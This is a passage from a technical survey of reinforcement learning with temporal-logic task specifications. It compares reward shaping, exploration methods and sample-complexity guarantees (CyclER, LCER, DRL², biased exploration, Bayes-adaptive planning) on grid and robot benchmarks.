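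$$\gamma \geq (1-\varepsilon)^{1/(M+1)}$$

where $M$ limits how late a failing run can still visit an accepting state. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1{,}000$, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.99999. The robot that fails once in a million laps would need an $M$ of at least a million.

If the designer can measure distances, a second version of CyclER can also reward the agent between subgoals. At each step, the agent earns its progress towards the next transition on the route, divided by the largest possible distance and by $|c|$, the number of transitions on the route. On a route with four transitions in a space 10 m across, moving 0.5 m closer earns 0.0125. Each subgoal has its own distance, so progress towards the next one counts even if another is further away. A single robustness score for the whole formula would not reflect that progress, because the furthest subgoal determines the score.

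### Experiments with a competing reward

Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot environments. In ZonesEnv, a robot had to keep visiting four coloured regions, with a small penalty for entering hazard areas. In ButtonsEnv, it had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and could collect bonuses elsewhere. The researchers trained all the agents using PPO with five random seeds and tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method. CyclER used distances in the two robot environments but not in FlatWorld.

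The table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, then the ordinary reward. TLTL is the robustness reward of Li and colleagues, and BHNR computes robustness over a limited window of the run.

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0, 45.3 | 1.8, −27.8 | 2.6, 30.4 |
| LCER | 0.0, 103.4 | 0.0, −3.8 | 0.0, 118.8 |
| LCER without the ordinary reward | 0.8, 30.8 | 0.0, −2.7 | 0.6, 13.2 |
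| TLTL | Not tested | 0.0, −4.0 | 0.0, 9.6 |
| BHNR | Not tested | 0.0, −0.8 | 0.0, 35.8 |

LCER collected more than twice as much bonus reward as CyclER in FlatWorld and almost four times as much in ButtonsEnv, but never completed a lap. When trained without the bonuses, it completed some laps in both environments, so the bonuses had been distracting it. It still completed far fewer than CyclER, and none in ZonesEnv, so sparse rewards were a problem even without the distraction. In one FlatWorld run, the agent completed one lap and then turned back without making clear progress on a second.

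TLTL and BHNR also used distances, so distances alone were not enough. Robustness is a poor guide to an endless task because it hardly distinguishes a run with one lap from a run with three. It can also rank a run that visits red and green below one that visits no target and enters the forbidden blue region. FlatWorld provides a cleaner comparison of CyclER and LCER than the two robot environments do. LCER used no distances in the robot environments, so those results do not show how much of CyclER's lead came from distances.

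CyclER also learned faster than LCER on a simpler FlatWorld task, which had no purple regions and only required the agent to visit the red and yellow regions in turn. Both methods learned this task, but CyclER ended with a higher return.

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the agent attempts the task at all. In theory, a large enough weight always makes the formula come first. If the policies that are best for the formula beat all others by at least $g$ in $V_\pi$, it is enough that

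$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{g\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $g = 0.1$, the threshold is 500. Designers rarely know $g$, so in practice they have to try several values.

In FlatWorld, the agent trained with CyclER at $\lambda = 100$ made no accepting visits and earned an ordinary reward of 62.7. With $\lambda = 300$ it made 2.0 visits and earned 37.2, and with $\lambda = 400$ it made 2.1 and earned 34.3. The main experiment also used 400 but earned 45.3, so the small difference between 300 and 400 probably means little. An agent trained with CyclER's reward alone made 2.2 visits and incidentally earned an ordinary reward of 27.4. Including the ordinary reward in training at $\lambda = 300$ or 400 therefore made the agent earn more of it, with little or no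 reduction in accepting visits.

Unless it also uses distances, CyclER gives no extra help on a task such as $\mathsf{eventually}\ \mathsf{always}\ y$, because the automaton has no intermediate stages to reward. Large automata can also have enough cycles to slow training, but the search found only 14 for FlatWorld, 44 for ZonesEnv and 4 for ButtonsEnv, too few to slow it noticeably.

### Why no amount of data is always enough

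A robot that completes two laps in a test run may still fail to patrol forever. This also limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the user chooses, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples it needs must be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that they exist for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

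In a situation like their central example, a robot stands in front of two doors and must eventually reach the mail room. One door leads there and the other leads to a room with no way out, but the robot does not know which is which. Each push opens the door being pushed with a small probability $p$. If the robot keeps pushing one door until it opens, it succeeds with probability 1 if that door leads to the mail room and 0 otherwise.

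Until a door opens, the robot can only guess. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 pushes have a 1% chance of opening either door. In general, the number of samples $N$ must satisfy

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 samples if $p = 0.01$ and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The robot does not know $p$, so any number of samples it collects will be too small in some building.

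Discounting avoids the difficulty by giving slow successes almost no value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the right door has a value of only about 0.0001. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore pick either door, although under the LTL objective that choice determines whether it is certain to succeed or certain to fail.

Better exploration would not help, because the proof also covers learners that can sample any action in any state. The result also applies beyond patrols. The coffee task has no guarantee of this kind unless it has a time limit, because "eventually" lets the robot take as long as it likes. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for reaching a goal and for staying safe. In the safety case, one action keeps the agent in a safe state forever and another lets it leave with probability $p$, and the agent cannot tell the two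 actions apart until it leaves.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing LTL algorithms on the two-door problem, for values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples they needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

All of this is consistent with the guarantee for eventual discounting, which describes the best policy for a given $\gamma$ but does not bound the number of samples an agent needs to find it.

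### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee is possible if the designer knows how quickly the environment reveals its long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this with the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is the number of steps after which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run has visited every state in such a set twice. It is defined for the slowest policy among those that always choose the same action in the same state. For the two doors with $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $T$ is about three million.

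Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from data. It treats every action that it has tried fewer than $k$ times as if it led straight to permanent success, so the best policy for the estimated model keeps trying unfamiliar actions. The algorithm follows that policy for $T$ steps, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unfamiliar action within $T$ steps. With a suitable $k$, the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples grows roughly as

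$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

The guarantee requires a very large number of samples, even for a small problem. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The product had only 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula for $k$ gives about 71 million samples per action in each state, and even then the policy is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. They suspect that far fewer samples would be enough, and a second experiment with smaller values of $k$ supports this.

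A designer who doesn't know $T$ may know the smallest nonzero transition probability $p_{\min}$, which gives the bound

$$T \leq 2|S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}$$

On the same grid, $p_{\min}$ is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. The assumption is enough for a proof, but the bound it gives is too loose to be a practical estimate of training time.

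Perez and colleagues describe another algorithm, by Fu and Topcu, that needs to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed for a class of repeated-visit tasks, assuming the learner can sample any state and action. It leaves the extension to the full range of automaton tasks for future work. An algorithm can also report a provable bound on its policy's error after a fixed amount of training, but in the worst case that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

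The simplest way to get a guarantee is to give the task a fixed horizon. For example, a PAC algorithm exists for "visit the mail room at least once in every 50 steps, for 1,000 steps". In plain LTL, such time limits require very long formulas, because even "$a$ holds for 100 steps" needs 100 terms. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend specification languages with a shorter notation for time limits.

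## Directing exploration with the automaton

Relabelling and planning with options let an agent learn more from each step, but the agent still has to take useful steps. The automaton shows which stages are closest to completion, so an agent can use it to decide where to explore. But it doesn't show which transitions are easy or even possible in the environment, so the agent has to learn that from experience.

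### Values for automaton states

DRL² (Directed Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic), by Bagatella and colleagues, calculates a value for each automaton state and uses it as a potential for shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues did something similar, but their calculation assumed the agent could choose any transition. DRL² instead treats the automaton as a Markov reward process, an MDP without actions. The automaton moves from state $u$ to state $u'$ with probability $K(u,u')$.

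Under eventual discounting, the values satisfy

$$V(u) = r(u) + g(u) \sum_{u'} K(u,u')\, V(u')$$

where $r(u) = 1$ and $g(u) = \gamma$ if $u$ is accepting, and otherwise $r(u) = 0$ and $g(u) = 1$. This is one linear equation per state, with the solution

$$V = (I - GK)^{-1} r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ has the factors $g(u)$ on its diagonal. The sink has a value of zero, and we leave it out of the matrix so that the inverse exists. The calculation takes almost no time for automata with fewer than 100 states.

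When the automaton moves from $u$ to $u'$, the agent receives an added reward of

$$g(u)\,V(u') - V(u)$$

Bagatella and colleagues print this formula with $g(u')$ in place of $g(u)$, but the potentials cancel over a run only with $g(u)$.

### Why observed frequencies are not enough

The obvious choice for $K$ is the frequency of each transition so far. In the earlier example of a patrol between the mail room and the office, the automaton has a sink and three other states: $u_0$ at the start of a lap, $u_1$ after the mail room, and the accepting state $u_2$.

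Suppose that the robot has explored at random. From $u_0$, it reached the mail room on 1% of steps and broke a decoration on 3%. From $u_1$, it broke a decoration on 3% of steps and never reached the office. The equations are then

$$V(u_1) = 0.97\,V(u_1), \qquad V(u_0) = 0.96\,V(u_0) + 0.01\,V(u_1)$$

and both values are zero. The robot gets no added reward for reaching the mail room, because nothing it has seen connects the mail room to a completed lap.

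DRL² starts from the assumption that all possible next states are equally likely, including staying put. From $u_0$ and $u_1$, the robot then stays, advances or fails with probability 1/3 each. From $u_2$, it starts a new lap or fails with probability 1/2 each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equations become

$$V(u_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(u_1), \qquad V(u_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(u_2), \qquad V(u_2) = 1 + 0.45\,V(u_0)$$

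which give values of about 0.28, 0.56 and 1.13. The table compares the added rewards.

| Move | Observed frequencies | Optimistic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any step that leaves the robot in $u_0$ or $u_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the mail room | 0 | 0.28 |
| Breaking a decoration before the mail room | 0 | −0.28 |
| Breaking a decoration after the mail room | 0 | −0.56 |
| Reaching the office to complete the lap | 1 | 0.56 |
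| Starting the next lap | −1 | −0.87 |

Under the optimistic assumption, the robot has an incentive to visit the mail room and avoid decorations before it has completed a lap. The added rewards sum to about −0.03 over a full lap, so they hardly affect the value of patrolling.

### Updating the assumption

The agent gradually replaces the optimistic assumption with evidence. DRL² represents its uncertainty about the probabilities from each state with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. If the automaton allows $m$ next states, each gets a parameter of $\alpha/m$, which works like a number of imaginary observations. After $c(u,u')$ real transitions from $u$ to $u'$, the expected probability is

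$$\mathbb{E}[K(u,u')] = \frac{\alpha/m + c(u,u')}{\alpha + \sum_v c(u,v)}$$

With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, a robot that reached the mail room on 100 of 10,000 steps from $u_0$ would estimate the probability at 3.9% instead of the observed 1%. DRL² samples several sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and averages the resulting values.

Steps that leave the automaton state unchanged have no effect on these values, because waiting carries no discount. If the robot in $u_1$ advances with probability $p$ and fails with probability $f$, then

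$$V(u_1) = \frac{p}{p+f}\,V(u_2)$$

At first this ratio is 1/2. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the robot would have to break about 670 decorations from $u_1$, without reaching the office, to lower it to 1/4. Bagatella and colleagues used this value on grids and 100,000 on robots, where the same change would take about 67,000 failures. In their grid tests, values below 100 generally worked less well, while higher values still gave good guidance. The initial assumption therefore seems to have mattered more than the updates.

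The calculation also requires that the agent can fail the task. If the patrol had no decorations, every state would have a value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, and the agent would earn no bonus for reaching the mail room. DRL² therefore adds a virtual sink to automata without a real one. When Bagatella and colleagues removed it, performance on tasks with a sequence of zones fell to that of an agent with no exploration bonus.

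They expect the virtual sink to lose its influence as the agent gains experience, because the agent never reaches it. By the formula above, that influence falls only when the agent advances, so waiting does not reduce it. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and three possible next states, the agent has to advance from a state about 2,700 times to raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9.

### When the best policy stays the same

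After $n$ accepting visits, the added rewards of a run that ends in automaton state $u$ sum to

$$\gamma^n V(u) - V(u_0)$$

The first term vanishes if the agent keeps visiting accepting states. Bagatella and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the shaped reward meets this condition, it is also optimal for the original reward. Runs that end in the sink don't change this result, because the sink has a value of zero.

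A robot that stalls elsewhere keeps part of the added reward. If it visits the mail room and then waits forever, its shaped return is $0.56 - 0.28 = 0.28$. A policy that patrols forever with probability $q$, and otherwise breaks a decoration at once, has a shaped return of $10q - 0.28$. Stalling therefore has the higher shaped return if $q$ is below about 0.056, although it never satisfies the formula.

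The theorem doesn't strictly cover the grid experiments, because they used ordinary discounting for Q-learning. With eventual discounting, most actions in the grids had the same value, and the agent would have taken too long to finish its task.

### Tests on grids and robots

On grids, Bagatella and colleagues compared DRL² with LCER, a count-based bonus and plain Q-learning, with ten seeds per method. The agents had three kinds of task:

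- walk 7, 9 or 11 cells along a corridor one cell wide without leaving it,
- visit several large zones in order,
- keep circling through up to four zones without entering the area in the middle.

DRL² learned more efficiently than the other methods as the tasks got harder. From the first episode, it penalised the agent for leaving the corridor. The count-based method used a potential of $1/\sqrt{n(u)}$, where $n(u)$ is the number of visits to automaton state $u$. After 100 visits to the initial state and one to the sink, it would reward failure with $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so it discourages failure only after the agent has failed many times.

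LCER can ignore past failures by relabelling them, but it doesn't direct the agent to new places. When the researchers moved the zones close to the start, so the agent could reach them with little exploration, LCER did as well as DRL². It also did particularly well when the agent had to reach a zone and stay there, a task with a jump but few stages.

A much simpler change, replacing the rewards of 0 and 1 with −1 and 1, was also effective on the easier tasks. Like the move penalty that Koenig and Simmons studied, it favours untried actions. It matched DRL² in the easy corridor but did poorly on the circular tasks.

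They also tried values that assumed the agent could choose its transitions, as Toro Icarte and colleagues had done, but these worked on only some tasks. With eventual discounting, an agent with full control can succeed from almost every state, so the states have similar values and the added rewards carry little information.

The robot tests used SAC on six tasks. A robot arm had to stretch out without moving sideways or line up three cubes. HalfCheetah had to run through four positions or do front flips forever. A four-legged robot had to walk down a corridor or through two zones. The results were much noisier than on the grids. DRL² was competitive with the best baselines on the easier tasks and seemed to do better on those that required more exploration. LCER was less effective here, possibly because some of its relabelled states can never occur and a neural network generalises from them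 to real ones.

Like other rewards based only on the automaton state, those of DRL² don't help the agent find its next subgoal.

### Exploratory actions that head for a subgoal

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and change how the agent explores. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) extends $\epsilon$-greedy exploration with "biased" actions, chosen to move the agent toward the next subgoal. It splits the exploration probability $\epsilon$ into $\delta_b$ for biased actions and $\delta_e$ for random ones.

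To choose biased actions, the algorithm combines the automaton with a map that it learns during training:

1. Before training, it removes transitions that would require the robot to be in two cells at once. It then counts the remaining transitions from each automaton state to acceptance.
2. At each step, it finds the automaton states that are one transition closer to acceptance, and the cells that would trigger those transitions.
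3. It looks for the shortest path on the map to one of these cells, and treats cells that would trigger any other change of state as obstacles.
4. If several paths are equally short, it picks the most reliable. The biased action is the one most likely to take the robot to the next cell on that path.

The map records how often each action led from one cell to another. As with relabelling, what the robot learns at one stage helps it at the others.

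To estimate the benefit, consider the earlier corridor with two actions per step. If half the agent's actions are biased and half random, it makes the right move with probability 0.75. It gets through 10 moves about once in 18 attempts instead of once in 1,024, and through 20 moves about once in 315 attempts instead of once in about a million.

This calculation assumes the map already contains the corridor. If the agent doesn't know where a subgoal is or how to reach it, the biased actions are no better than random ones. It therefore still has to discover each subgoal once.

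Kantaros and Wang tested three schedules for reducing the bias on 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 grids, where each action worked as intended 70–80% of the time. They compared the schedules with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, Boltzmann exploration (which favours actions with higher estimated values) and UCB (which favours rarely tried actions). The table gives the probability of satisfying the task on the largest grid after about 15 to 20 minutes of training, averaged over all starting cells and five runs.

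| Task | States in the product | Strong bias | Medium bias | Weak bias | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three places, with one rule about their order | 17,500 | Poor | 0.58 | 0.71 | Near 0 |
| Five places in any order | 82,500 | Poor | 0.55 | 0.64 | Below 0.05 |
| Endless surveillance of four places | 40,000 | Poor | 0.51 | 0.45 | Below 0.2 |
| Either of two sets of three places | 160,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

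On the smallest grid, the baselines usually caught up within a few thousand episodes. A method that calculated the best policy from the true transition probabilities solved the smaller problems, often faster, but ran out of memory on the largest grid.

A strong bias probably failed on three tasks because the robot kept following the same paths and learned little about the rest of the grid. On the fourth task, though, the weak schedule did badly on the 20 by 20 grid, perhaps because the bias faded before the robot had learned enough.

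The map does not have to be accurate, because the agent only needs it to identify which action is most likely to lead to a neighbouring cell. On the first task, performance hardly changed when map updates stopped after 30 episodes on the smallest grid and 100 on the middle one. The map also plays no part in the Q-learning updates, so its errors can slow learning but don't bias the estimated values.

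Kantaros and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, biased actions make the robot more likely to reach the next automaton state in the fewest possible steps. A designer can't check the conditions in advance because they depend on the unknown transition probabilities. The result also doesn't guarantee that the robot is more likely to finish the whole task.

### Biased actions in continuous spaces

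A map of cells is impractical when positions are continuous. In *Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications*, Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) instead train a neural network, before reinforcement learning starts, to choose the action that exploration is biased toward. For many starting points and goals, they simulate every action 20 times, discard the actions most likely to hit an obstacle, and label as correct the remaining action that leaves the shortest route to the goal. The network learns to predict this label from the robot's position, its goal and the nearest obstacles.

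They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with 23 possible actions. A trial succeeded if the robot reached accepting states at least twice in 500 steps without breaking a rule. The table gives success rates in the four environments used for training and in four others.

| Task | Training environments | New environments | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions, 10–12 obstacles | 72.5% | 63% | About 0% |
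| Four regions with one ordering rule, 3–5 obstacles | 70.8% | 62.5% | DQN 22.5%, PPO and SAC 0% |
| Two regions in order and two forever, 3–5 obstacles | 88.3% | 42.5% | 0% |

On the easiest task, with three regions and 3–5 obstacles, SAC did best and the biased method came second, ahead of PPO and DQN (a deep Q-network).

Every method had the same total training time, including the time to train the network. However, the network had already learned how to get around obstacles, using simulations and planned routes, while the baselines had to learn this from the task reward. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the automaton from the benefit of a good navigator.

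### What knowing the machine saves

Bourel and colleagues apply optimistic exploration to probabilistic reward machines, in which the same event can lead to different states. In their example, a robot has to do laundry in a washing machine that starts with probability 0.95 if the robot has an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't. The agent can see the reward machine's state but has to learn its transition probabilities.

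The algorithm keeps a range of plausible probabilities for the environment and the reward machine. It follows the policy that would collect the most reward in the best plausible case, and replans when its data on some action or event has doubled.

The regret bounds compared earlier, for the office and a machine with 10 states and four relevant events in each, reflect how much the agent has to learn. An agent that uses the structure learns $108 \times 4 = 432$ cases about the environment and $10 \times 4 = 40$ about the machine, instead of $108 \times 4 \times 10 = 4{,}320$ combined cases.

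The regret bound for this algorithm also grows with the diameter of the product, which is the expected number of steps to get between its two most distant states under the best policy for doing so. For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues replace most of this dependence with a smaller distance, measured only between automaton states that the agent could enter on its next step. In one example, the automaton is a ring of 100 states, and the agent can move one place in either direction. The environment has two states, and the probability of moving between them is 0.1. The diameter is then about 501 steps, while the smaller distance is at most about 21.

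They also prove that in some environments, every algorithm has a regret of at least about

$$\sqrt{D\,O\,A\,T}$$

where $D$ is the diameter, $O$ the number of environment states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. This holds even if the agent knows the machine and its rewards in full. Knowing the task therefore doesn't remove the need to explore the environment.

### Planning with a belief about the environment

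An optimistic agent considers only the best plausible environment, while a Bayesian agent weighs every plausible environment by its probability and can choose an action partly for what it would learn. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adds the agent's belief about the environment to the state of the product. On grids, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution for each cell and action. In continuous environments, it is a set of neural-network models, each with a probability.

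Before each action, the agent builds a search tree by simulating many runs. For each run, it draws a possible environment from its belief and tracks the automaton state. A run stops early if the automaton can no longer accept. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value and updates its belief with what happened. A shaping reward encourages the agent to visit each intermediate automaton state once per round.

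They compared this planner with a model-free method on a slippery 10 by 10 grid and on a cart with a pole.

| Task | Episodes with planning | Episodes without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one place | 200 | 200 |
| Visit two places in order, avoiding a third | 75 | 125 |
| Visit three places in order | 75 | 125 |
| Keep visiting two places | 300 | 400 |
| Keep the pole up and avoid unsafe areas | 180 | 250 |
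| The same, with a place to keep visiting | 160 | 220 |

The two methods had similar final success rates, both above 96% on the first three tasks. The planner completed the three-place task almost 100% of the time after 75 episodes when it tracked the automaton state inside the search tree, but only 8% of the time when it did not.

Without the shaping reward, the planner needed 175 episodes on the same task, more than the model-free method, so planning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

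The learned model can also make training safer. Hau and Abate had the agent switch to its second-best action when the best one was too likely to break a rule on the next step. After 40 episodes, this had reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, a small difference given the variation between runs.

### When the shortest route is the hardest

The shortest route in the automaton may be a poor choice in practice, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' test with obstacles. Suppose a robot can finish its task either by reaching platform A or by visiting B and then C. The only way onto A is a slippery ramp, and only 1% of attempts to climb it succeed. B and C are easy to reach.

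Kantaros and Wang acknowledge this weakness. Their method counts one transition to success through A, and visiting B doesn't reduce that number. Once the robot has reached A by luck, the map contains a path to it, so the biased actions steer the robot toward the ramp and around B. Further failures don't change this, because the map gives every known connection the same length. The robot can still find the better route through random actions, and the bias fades on a schedule the designer sets. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bias reached zero after 200,000 episodes.

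DRL² gives the robot no reason to visit B either. Let $V_s$ be the value of success. From B, the robot is equally likely to stay, succeed or fail, so $V(B) = V_s/2$. From the start, it can also move to B, which gives

$$V(\text{start}) = \frac{V(B) + V_s}{3} = \frac{V_s}{2}$$

The two values are equal, so the added reward for reaching B is zero. Slipping back down the ramp doesn't correct this because the automaton state stays the same. The value of B rises only after the robot has succeeded from there, and with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ it takes hundreds of successes to raise it much.

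The optimistic algorithm learns slowly from failed attempts. In an environment the size of the office, with a deterministic machine and a 5% error probability, the simpler of the two versions that Bourel and colleagues analyse would need about 5,500 attempts at the ramp to rule out a 10% success rate.

A Bayesian planner can revise its estimate of the success rate much sooner. If its prior is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, ten failed attempts lower the expected success rate from 50% to $1/12$, or about 8%. The planner can use the new estimate at its next step, but it has to build a search tree before every action. Hau and Abate tested it only on a 100-cell grid and the cart with a pole.
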